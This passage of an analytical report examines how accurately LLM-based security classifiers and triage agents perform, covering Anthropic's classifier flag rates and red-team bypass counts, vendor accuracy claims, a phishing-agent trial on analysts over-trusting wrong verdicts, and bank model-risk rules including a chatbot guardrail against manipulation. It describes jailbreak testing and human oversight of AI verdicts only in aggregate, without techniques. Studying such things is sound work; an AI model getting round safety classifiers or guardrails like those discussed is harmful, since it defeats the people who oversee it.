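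CrowdStrike, another security company, also tests its language-model triage agent against its own analysts' decisions, so the accuracy it reports measures agreement with those analysts.

### Flag rates at Anthropic

Companies that run chatbots sometimes publish how often their classifiers flag real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a system at the company that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines their scores.

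The team tested the system in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a classifier records verdicts without acting on them. The test covered a month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags.

The 0.05 percent flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms. If attacks are rare, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05 percent, even if all 500 flags were wrong. Few benchmarks have enough harmless cases to support such a low figure. Precision remains unknown because it depends on how many flags were correct. If the system caught every attack, precision would be 2 percent with 10 attacks among the million queries and 80 percent with 400. The flag rate also doesn't show how many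 attacks the system missed.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for an earlier system, but these figures measure different things. The 0.38 percent in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. The newer paper also gives flag rates for four designs on production queries, which allow a fairer comparison:

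| Design | Production queries flagged | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

By this measure, the flag rate fell by about a third from the previous generation, not by seven-eighths, and the final system flags more than the two intermediate designs. Its main advantage over them is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power of the more efficient one.

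The evidence about missed attacks comes from testers who tried to defeat the system. The table includes only serious bypasses, which produced detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. The final system may well be harder to defeat, but these counts alone don't establish it. They also depend on the testers' skill and persistence, and they don't estimate recall on real traffic.

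A flag rate also reflects the operator's choices. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that revised rules and retraining had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from allowing more requests.

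### The SANS survey

Surveys cover many more organisations, but they record people's experience. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports the answers of 536 IT and security professionals to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response, up from 45 percent in 2025. Their main complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong answers.

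The 63 percent figure does not measure how often AI tools were wrong, or show that they became less accurate. A tool that made one serious mistake in 10,000 verdicts could still give every user a bad experience. The share of respondents using AI in security also grew from 50 to 78 percent over the same year, which created more opportunities to notice failures.

Respondents also reported how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past 12 months. Thirty-two percent answered never, 23 percent one to five times, and 9 percent more than 20 times. These numbers can't be turned into error rates because the survey did not record how many answers the tools had given. They also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and "AI" covers everything from general chatbots to models that companies built themselves.

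Only 25 percent of respondents said they track recall and 17 percent the false positive rate, while 45 percent track savings in time and cost. A team that tracks only savings might not notice if a tool missed attacks. Forty-one percent run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which can reveal some missed attacks, but not those that both systems miss.

Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts. The survey had 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and several security vendors (SANS Institute, 2026). The critical findings are more credible because they go against some of these companies' interests. The report also calls for more training, which is in SANS's interest because it sells training.

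### A claim of 98 percent accuracy

Vendors publish the largest numbers. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that a product from Intezer had investigated 25 million alerts with 98 percent "verdict accuracy" and passed fewer than 2 percent to human analysts. Intezer advertises the product with the same figures, so it has a commercial interest in them. Neither the article nor *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), a summary by an Intezer marketing manager, explains how the correct verdicts were determined.

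Accuracy of 98 percent is unimpressive if very few of the alerts are attacks, and the article gives some indication of how many were. It reports that nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, or about 54 missed threats a year at an organisation with 450,000 alerts. One percent of 450,000 is 4,500, so the article's arithmetic is wrong as written. The number 54 makes sense if the organisation has about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, which is 1.2 percent of its alerts. In that case, a program that closed every alert unread would be 98.8 percent accurate.

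Intezer has been more open about earlier results. Intezer's *2024 in Review* (2024) covers 5.4 million alerts and gives separate accuracy figures for those the product escalated (93.45 percent) and those it closed without action (97.68 percent). Per 100,000 alerts, this works out as follows:

| Product's decision | Alerts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,810 | 3,560 | 250 |
| Closed without action | 68,400 | 66,813 | 1,587 |

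Overall accuracy for the two groups is 97.5 percent. But if the wrongly closed alerts were all real threats, the product caught only 3,560 of 5,147 threats, a recall of 69 percent. The true recall could be higher or lower, because some of the wrongly closed alerts may have been minor and another 28 percent of alerts, many of which received no definite verdict, fall into neither group.

In *3 Critical Metrics for Evaluating AI SOC Solutions*, the company's chief executive, Tevet (2025), calls the 93.45 percent "true positive accuracy" and defines it as the ability to identify real threats, which sounds like recall. In the 2024 review, however, the figure is for escalated alerts, which makes it precision. A buyer who relied on Tevet's definition could conclude that the product misses fewer than 7 percent of threats.

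*Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that Intezer's analysts review a random 5 percent of all alerts, including those the product closed, and that customers can approve or reject verdicts. Five percent of the 2024 total would be 270,000 alerts, enough for a precise estimate. However, the 2024 review attributes the 5 percent to analysts and customers together, and customers choose which verdicts to rate, so it may not be a random sample. The posts also don't explain whether reviewers see the product's verdict before they judge, or how often two reviewers agree.

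Intezer used a stronger check on other companies' products for some of the 25 million alerts. It scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51 percent of those cases, the machine's security software had already marked the threat as dealt with. The result supports Intezer's sales argument, and the machines may not have been a random sample. But the scans used a different method to re-examine cases that another tool had closed, which is how missed attacks are found. To test Intezer's own accuracy in a comparable way, outside investigators would need to use a different method to re-examine a random sample of the alerts its product closed.

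## Trials of how analysts respond to a model's verdicts

Organisations often have a person check a classifier's verdicts for errors. This works only if the person notices the errors, and people tend to rely too heavily on automated systems (automation bias). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. Confirming a false alarm is an error of commission. Accepting a "benign" verdict on an attack has elements of both, because the advice is wrong and the attack goes unflagged.

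The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. But relying on a detector can also help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which 865 people judged websites with the help of a phishing detector, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding the fraudulent sites. Whether reliance helps depends on how often the system is wrong compared with the person using it.

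Thurner and colleagues interviewed security practitioners, who said that as they delegate more to language models, they worry less about false positives and more about missing attacks through over-reliance on the models.

### The phishing triage trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how professional analysts work with an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or get people to open malicious files. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside the company to three groups:

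| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Hidden |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent's verdicts matched theirs on all 93, so Bono created mistakes for the analysts to catch by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching an explanation that suited the false verdict. A message impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, received the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

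Each analyst classified 25 emails, of which five were attacks. The agent labeled four of the attacks and one harmless email "malicious", and the remaining attack and 19 harmless emails "not malicious". Bono told the Aware group that about 80 percent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates in the queue. Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correctly identified attack was worth four points and a correctly identified harmless email one point.

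### A shorter queue and a visible verdict

The trial's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, but this figure is for a shorter queue that nobody in the trial worked through. In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts read only the rest. In the trial, everyone classified all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what the Aware group would have achieved by reading only the flagged ones.

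Most of the gain comes from the emails analysts no longer have to read. About 12 percent of the original sample was malicious, so an analyst without the agent opens more than eight emails for each attack. If the agent makes no mistakes, every email it leaves in the queue is an attack. The improvement falls from 6.5-fold to 3.1-fold with the less accurate agent simulated in the trial and attacks making up 20 percent of emails.

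Bono applies the same calculation to the Blind group's results and attributes 83 percent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 percent to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The shorter queue accounts for 78 to 87 percent under other assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of attacks. Reordering the queue alone would save time only if analysts stopped before reaching the end.

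The Aware group took an average of 50.5 minutes to finish the full queue and the control group took 56.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The paper labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only if they are in minutes and these two are totals for the queue.) The Aware group spent longer on each malicious email, at 2.8 minutes compared with the control group's 1.9.

### When the agent was wrong

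The two groups made these errors on the full queue:

| Type of email | Analysts' error | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent called malicious | Missed it | 18% | 12% |
| Attack that the agent called not malicious | Missed it | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email that the agent called not malicious | Flagged it | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious | Flagged it | 48% | 54% |

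Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those who saw no verdict (about 26 of 56 analysts, compared with about 9 of 52). These counts are calculated from percentages, which is possible because each analyst had only one such email. The true difference in miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

The agent's false alarms had no clear effect on analysts. Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve its "malicious" verdicts, and the extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. But the test was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the difference of 6 points is compatible with a true increase of more than 20. The Aware group also confirmed more than half of the false alarms, so many false alarms survived review, even if the agent's verdict was not the reason.

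The order of the emails may explain part of the increase in missed attacks. In the Aware group's queue, the attack the model had wrongly passed always came after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not report it.

Accepting a "not malicious" verdict was often a reasonable choice in this trial. Analysts earned four points for catching an attack and one for passing a harmless email, so it was worth flagging any email with more than a 20 percent chance of being malicious. They had been told that the chance was about 5 percent for emails the agent had passed. Unless the email itself looked suspicious enough to raise that chance above 20 percent, agreeing with the agent was the better choice, and it was also faster.

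The verdicts also prevented many false alarms. On the 20 emails that the agent passed, each analyst missed an average of 0.29 more attacks and raised 4 fewer false alarms with the verdicts than without them, or about 14 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. If a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, analysts would have done better on these emails without the verdicts. The ratio depends on how many attacks the agent wrongly passes.

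These figures could differ for an agent's natural mistakes. The attacks wrongly passed in the trial were ones the agent had originally recognised, and the control group caught 83 percent of them. Attacks that actually deceive an agent may also be harder for people to spot. The explanations could affect the figures too. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

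### What human review added

The error rates can be used to compare several ways of dividing the work. The table applies them to 100 queues, with 500 attacks and 2,000 harmless emails in total, and keeps the agent's accuracy as it was in the trial:

| Who decides | Emails analysts read | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 2,500 | 411 | 713 |
| Agent alone | 0 | 400 | 100 |
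| Analysts, reading only the emails the agent flagged | 500 | 352 | 54 |
| Analysts, reading everything with the agent's verdicts | 2,500 | 406 | 320 |

When analysts check only the emails the agent flagged, they clear 46 of its 100 false alarms but also wrongly dismiss 48 of the 400 attacks it caught. This is a net loss if missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. This kind of review cannot increase the number of attacks found, because analysts never see the attacks the agent missed.

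Analysts in the trial caught 54 percent of the attacks that the agent had wrongly passed, though Bono argues that showing them the emails it passed has little benefit because they usually agree with it. In the table, reviewing the 2,000 passed emails catches 54 of the 100 attacks among them, but adds 266 false alarms and takes about 60 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent misses attacks. If only 5 of the 2,000 emails were attacks, the same 60 hours would find fewer than three.

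The analysts did poorly in the comparison, but they worked under unusual conditions. They had no colleagues to ask and did not know the company whose email they were reading. They were also seeing the agent for the first time and knew its approximate accuracy, whereas analysts in daily work may become more or less trusting as they gain experience. Bono excluded 13 people who had scored below 40 percent and reports that this did not change the overall findings.

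### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a larger benefit from AI assistance. The alliance, an industry association, compared analysts working manually with analysts using Dropzone AI, a commercial product that investigates alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) explains that the 148 participants worked on simulated alerts that had already been escalated, the stage at which a person has to confirm a malicious finding. The organisers randomly assigned participants to the two groups and scored their work against reference answers from experts.

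The group with Dropzone worked 45 to 61 percent faster and was "22–29% more accurate". The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* gives the results separately for the two scenarios, one involving Amazon cloud storage and the other a Microsoft login service. Accuracy here means correctly deciding whether the case needed further action:

| Scenario | With Dropzone | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
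| Amazon cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 29 points |
| Microsoft login service | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

The published gains are therefore in percentage points. Wrong conclusions fell from 32 to 3 percent in one scenario and from 37 to 15 percent in the other. These effects are large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the participants caused them.

The study tested 148 people, but on only two scenarios. If a product investigates both correctly, nearly everyone who uses it will appear more accurate. A third case that it got wrong could make them appear less accurate. The results are good evidence that a helpful investigation makes analysts faster and more accurate, but they cannot show how often the product's investigations are right or how often analysts would notice a mistake. Because the alerts had already been escalated, the study also did not test what happens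 when a model calls an attack harmless.

Dropzone had an interest in the outcome. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project, but that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data and Dropzone did not influence the findings. But the alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) presents the study as a report by both organisations.

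### Reviewing every alert or acting automatically

An organisation could also let a model act on its own verdicts, for example by disconnecting a machine or suspending an account. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares this with human review in a simulation. In one version, a simulated reviewer examines every alert, with a delay that depends on working hours. In the other, the system isolates the affected machine or account if the model labels the alert "malicious" with confidence of at least 0.8, closes the alert if the label is "benign", and sends all other alerts to the reviewer.

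| | Review of every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | 0 | 16 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | 0 | 2 |

Automatic containment was faster for the attacks it stopped, but it stopped 15 fewer. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so they do not show that any particular attack would have ended 20 minutes sooner. Neither approach could have contained all 73 attacks, because the earlier detection tools raised alerts for only 39 of them.

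The simulation probably overstates how well the human reviewer performs. Its description gives review times but no error rate for the reviewer. If reviewers missed 18 percent of attacks, about the rate in the phishing trial's control group, full review would contain about 26 attacks instead of 32. Full review would lose its advantage only if reviewers missed 47 percent. In the phishing trial, analysts missed that large a share only after seeing a false "not malicious" verdict.

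A wrongful action might be isolating an engineer who was dealing with an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day, while all automatic actions fell from 16 to 14. These figures come from a simulated organisation that faces almost 50 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, there would still be about two wrongful actions a day, but only about one justified action a week. The paper recommends limiting automatic action to high-confidence cases where a mistake would do little damage.

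### Alerts judged benign

Automatic containment acted on 16 of about 76 alerts a day and sent 6 for review, so the system closed roughly 54 without anyone reading them. The phishing agent also normally closes alerts unread. The use of such tools is growing. Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, reports that a Microsoft triage agent takes on about 80 percent of alerts from the company's Defender security products, although it does not necessarily close them.

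Security staff may be most cautious about AI verdicts that a person is already likely to check. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), the SANS survey's author said respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. A wrong confirmation leads to an investigation that may uncover the mistake, while classifying an alert as harmless can end the investigation.

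Reviewing a sample of closed alerts can reveal some missed attacks, but reviewers may find fewer if they see the model's verdict. If they behaved like the phishing trial's analysts, they would find 54 percent of the missed attacks in the sample with the verdict visible and 83 percent with it hidden. Analysts who see the verdict in daily work may also overlook mistakes, so their agreement can make the model look more accurate than it is. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, the 38 benign verdicts that nobody overturned are compatible with an error rate of up to about 8 percent if analysts noticed every mistake, but up to about 14 percent if they noticed only 54 percent of them.

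Hiding the verdict also leads reviewers to flag more legitimate emails. Suppose 1,000 closed emails contain 50 attacks. At the control group's error rates, reviewers who didn't see the verdict would flag about 374 emails, of which only 42 would be attacks. Reviewers who saw it would flag about 160, of which 27 would be attacks. Experts would therefore need to check the audit's results before anyone used them to estimate recall. As a compromise, analysts could record their own judgement before they see the model's. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance.

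Another approach is to restrict which alerts the model may close, so that fewer attacks depend on its verdict. The system recommended in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* sends rare, severe warnings and alerts with a high risk score directly to analysts. Google's Gemini 4 reads the others and can close one only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The model missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

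The model still made many mistakes. In the first three periods it closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had also triggered another alert that stayed open. An attack that triggers only one alert could be missed if the model closes that alert.

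## Costs of error and validation rules in banking

Banks screen payments for fraud, computer networks for intrusions and staff messages for misconduct. More recently, they have also screened customers' requests to chatbots. Mistakes in this screening can cost customers money or delay their payments. US supervisors have had detailed guidance on testing banks' models since 2011, but the version they issued in April 2026 leaves out generative AI, the technology behind most LLM security classifiers.

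### What each mistake costs

| What the classifier screens | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A genuine payment is late, and staff have to deal with the customer | The customer or the bank loses the money |
| Network alerts | An analyst investigates nothing | An intruder stays in the bank's systems |
| Staff messages | A compliance officer reads harmless messages | Misconduct continues, and the bank may face a penalty |
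| Requests to a chatbot | A customer can't get help | The chatbot may reveal data or follow an attacker's instructions |

For payments, the loss from a missed fraud is roughly the amount of the payment, so the best threshold depends on that amount. Suppose that stopping a genuine payment costs $10 in staff time and lost goodwill, an invented figure, and that the bank bears the whole loss from a fraud. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 10 / (10 + amount):

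| Payment | Stop it if the chance of fraud exceeds | Genuine payments worth stopping to prevent one fraud |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10% | Up to 9 |
| $990 | 1% | Up to 99 |
| $9,990 | 0.1% | Up to 999 |

A single threshold for all payments would therefore be wrong for most of them. For large payments, the classifier has to distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of fraud from a 1 percent chance, and the confidence figure a language model writes in its output is unlikely to be that precise. The $10 also leaves out harm to the customer, such as a late rent payment.

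An intrusion has no fixed cost, because one missed alert can lead to many payments. In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five transfers went through, and $81 million of the money disappeared in the Philippines. Reuters later reported that the New York Fed had examined the other orders more closely partly because they contained the word "Jupiter", which was part of a Manila bank branch's address and also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. Anyone who labelled this alert only by whether the sanctions match was correct would record a false positive, even though the alert helped to stop most of the theft.

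### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervise US banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. Model risk here means the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output.

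The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, from the law firm Orrick (2026), notes that nothing replaced it. Banks no longer have the statement's specific advice on avoiding duplicate tests and updating these models quickly. Anti-money-laundering models now come under the general guidance if they meet its definition of a model.

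The guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance was aimed at those with at least $1 billion. The consulting firm KPMG warns smaller banks against treating $30 billion as a strict cutoff, because the agencies also consider the guidance relevant to those with significant model risk.

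A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these tools through their ordinary risk management, so banks are still responsible for them. KPMG similarly advises banks not to treat the exclusion as permission to ignore these tools.

### Whether a small text classifier is covered

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, but its principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies do not mention security classifiers or define "generative", so the positions below are inferences from their wording:

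| Type of classifier | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detection rules | Not covered | The definition excludes them |
| Small fine-tuned model that outputs only a score, such as DeBERTa-v3 | Covered | It uses statistical methods to turn text into a number, and it does not generate text |
| Small text-generating model fine-tuned to output a label | Unclear | It performs classification, but the underlying model is generative |
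| General language model with a prompt | Not covered | It is generative |
| Agent that investigates alerts | Not covered | It is agentic |

The guidance could therefore cover one classifier and exclude another that reads the same alerts and makes the same mistakes. If a bank replaced a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector with a prompted general model, the guidance would no longer cover its detector, even if the new system were harder to test.

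Covered models are not always tested thoroughly. The agencies recommend more rigorous oversight for models that affect important decisions or large portfolios, and a bank may judge a model immaterial and do little more than monitor it. A classifier that ranks alerts for analysts to read could reasonably receive less scrutiny than one that closes alerts unread.

### What validation involves

Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design and data make sense, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor it in use. Validation normally takes place before the model is first used. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest that the bank limit its use of the model or monitor it more closely.

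Comparing outputs with outcomes is easier for some models than for others. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid a loan, and customers report many fraudulent payments, but an intrusion that a classifier missed may never be discovered. The agencies do not explain how to validate a model when the outcome is unknown. They also set no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, and leave each bank to choose performance thresholds. A bank could follow the guidance in good faith and still measure only the precision of its alerts.

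The agencies recommend out-of-time testing, which uses data from a later period than the training data. This can reveal some of the distribution shift that made small detectors fail on new sources. The agencies also advise banks to consider risks shared by models that rely on the same data or methods, such as two classifiers built on the same base model.

In other respects the new guidance is less demanding. Orrick points out that it drops the detailed discussion of override analysis, in which a bank studies cases where staff overruled a model. For a triage classifier, this analysis could show whether analysts correct its mistakes or introduce new ones, both of which happened in the phishing trial. The guidance also puts less weight on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. It still calls for objective experts with enough independence and influence to get a model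 changed, but says the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure.

Many banks buy their detectors. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still recommend that banks validate the product, learn about its development data and monitor its accuracy. This is difficult if the vendor won't disclose its training sources. The advice on vendors may change. In September, US supervisors invited comments on a proposal about outside suppliers in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

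### Supervision of generative AI

When the agencies issued the guidance, they promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management in general and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July the consulting firm CRA (2026) still described the request as planned. There is no public sign that the agencies had issued it by early December, so its specific questions are unknown.

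On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners that addresses the excluded systems (OCC, 2026). It is named "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order adopted for AI. According to a footnote, the principles in the April guidance apply to non-generative, non-agentic AI, which makes the new framework more relevant to generative and agentic systems. The framework covers fraud detection, among other uses.

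The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, not by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, a small classifier that can block payments or close alerts would warrant stricter controls than a large model that only summarises them.

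Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human oversight. A person either approves each output before the bank acts on it, or monitors the system and can step in. The framework also suggests that monitoring could cover rare but seriously harmful events as well as average performance, which is useful advice for classifiers that look for rare attacks. However, the framework creates no requirements for banks, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do.

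A bank that uses a prompted model may still have to explain to supervisors how it tested the model, even though the April guidance does not cover such models. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, an umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79 percent of US banks published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

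### Britain, the EU and Singapore

CRA says countries increasingly differ in how they approach model and AI risk. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs. A classifier that returns only "malicious" or "benign" therefore fits the British definition more clearly than the American one, which requires a quantitative estimate. The principles call for independent validation, ongoing monitoring, and holding vendors' models to the same standards as a bank's own. They apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using internal models, so many smaller banks are outside their scope.

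EU law deals with this subject mainly through rules on technology risk. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud classifier therefore avoids the Act's strictest testing duties for that category. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have, and regularly test, ways of detecting unusual activity on their networks. Banks remain responsible for their obligations when they buy technology from others. These duties apply whether or not a detector is generative, but DORA sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate.

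The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Unlike the US guidance, the proposal explicitly included generative AI and AI agents. It covered testing before use, monitoring afterwards and the risks of AI from outside suppliers.

### False positives in staff surveillance

Public evidence of how well banks' classifiers work is scarce. One source is a 1LoD survey of senior surveillance and compliance staff, which *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in September. The survey covers the monitoring of staff communications for misconduct, not intrusion detection, and its results are compared with those of a similar survey from 2024.

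False positives were still the most significant problem and had not meaningfully improved since 2024, although banks had increased their spending on AI. Fifty-two percent of firms called them highly significant, and more than 90 percent still worked with large numbers of alerts. Only 7 percent gave regulatory pressure the same rating.

Like the SANS survey, this one records people's experience, not error rates. A bank could halve its false positive rate and still have as many false alarms if it monitored twice as many messages. The article does not give the number of respondents, so the precision of the percentages is unknown. Shield, which sells surveillance software, commissioned the survey and benefits from the conclusion that existing systems work badly.

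Shield's own data, from evaluations of millions of messages, is more favourable. Its product generated about a third as much "alert noise" as older systems and about three times as many escalations that staff could act on. Suppose an older system raised 900 alerts, of which 10 led to action. If "noise" means all alerts, Shield's product would raise 300, of which 30 would lead to action, and precision would rise from about 1 to 10 percent. The older system would also have missed at least two-thirds of the cases that deserved action. But neither comparison shows how many cases Shield's product missed, and the article does not explain who decided which escalations were useful. Its figure of "up to 44% higher accuracy" is the best result rather than an average.

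### Ryt Bank's in-house model

Ryt Bank in Malaysia uses a language model as its main interface, so customers can make a transfer by typing a request. In *Banking Done Right*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a system with fewer than 10 billion parameters that runs on the bank's own infrastructure. Several of the researchers work for the bank or for YTL AI Labs.

The same base model performs four jobs, each with its own instructions and a small set of extra trained weights. In one job, it acts as a guardrail that classifies each message as safe or unsafe before the rest of the system responds. The bank fine-tuned the guardrail on labelled examples of attempts to manipulate the system, requests for private data and other violations. It is unclear whether the US guidance would cover such a guardrail, because the underlying model generates text.

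Chua and colleagues say that regulation requires the model to be built in-house, because a bank must be able to verify the model's training data and control its updates. They argue that running a downloadable model on the bank's own machines would not be enough, since its training data may be unknown. They do not cite a specific rule. If supervisors elsewhere took the same view, many of the small models that appeal to banks for privacy reasons would be unsuitable, because they are built on someone else's base model.

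The researchers tested the system on 2,000 conversations that a language model had drafted and banking experts had revised. They compared their model with four from OpenAI and Google on accuracy, speed, cost, language and "risk tolerance", with each score scaled from 0 to 1. Compliance experts rated risk tolerance, which combines the guardrail's effectiveness with the avoidance of invented answers. The paper reports neither the guardrail's false positive rate nor its recall, so a guardrail that blocks many harmless requests could still receive a high rating. Chua and colleagues write that guardrails based on language models produce fewer false positives than fixed rules, but give no measurement.

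The paper reports one error rate from actual use. Hallucinations, or invented content, appeared in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases in production logs, mostly in answers to general questions. The bank tolerates up to 0.5 percent in payments and other high-stakes tasks and 2 percent elsewhere. At about 80,000 transactions a month, the stricter limit would allow up to 400 a month with invented content. Customers must approve each payment before it goes through, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong name or amount. This check does little to protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because that customer will approve the transfer.

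The guardrail's instructions also make some false positives hard to define. They classify attempts to change the tone or length of an answer as manipulation, so a customer who asks for a shorter explanation could count as an attacker. They also list fraud and theft as prohibited subjects, but customers use those words when they report a stolen card. Detectors in *PIDS-Bench* often flagged harmless text about security, and a bank's guardrail could make similar mistakes when customers need help urgently.

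When someone reports a new way of manipulating the system, the bank can update the guardrail's instructions within hours, for example by adding a phrase to a blocklist, and train the model on the attack later. These updates can reduce missed attacks, but a blocked phrase may also appear in harmless messages, so each update could change the false positive rate. If each of the 80,000 monthly transactions began with one harmless message, the guardrail would block 80 harmless messages a month at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and 800 at a rate of 1 percent.

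## Costs of error and testing practice in defence

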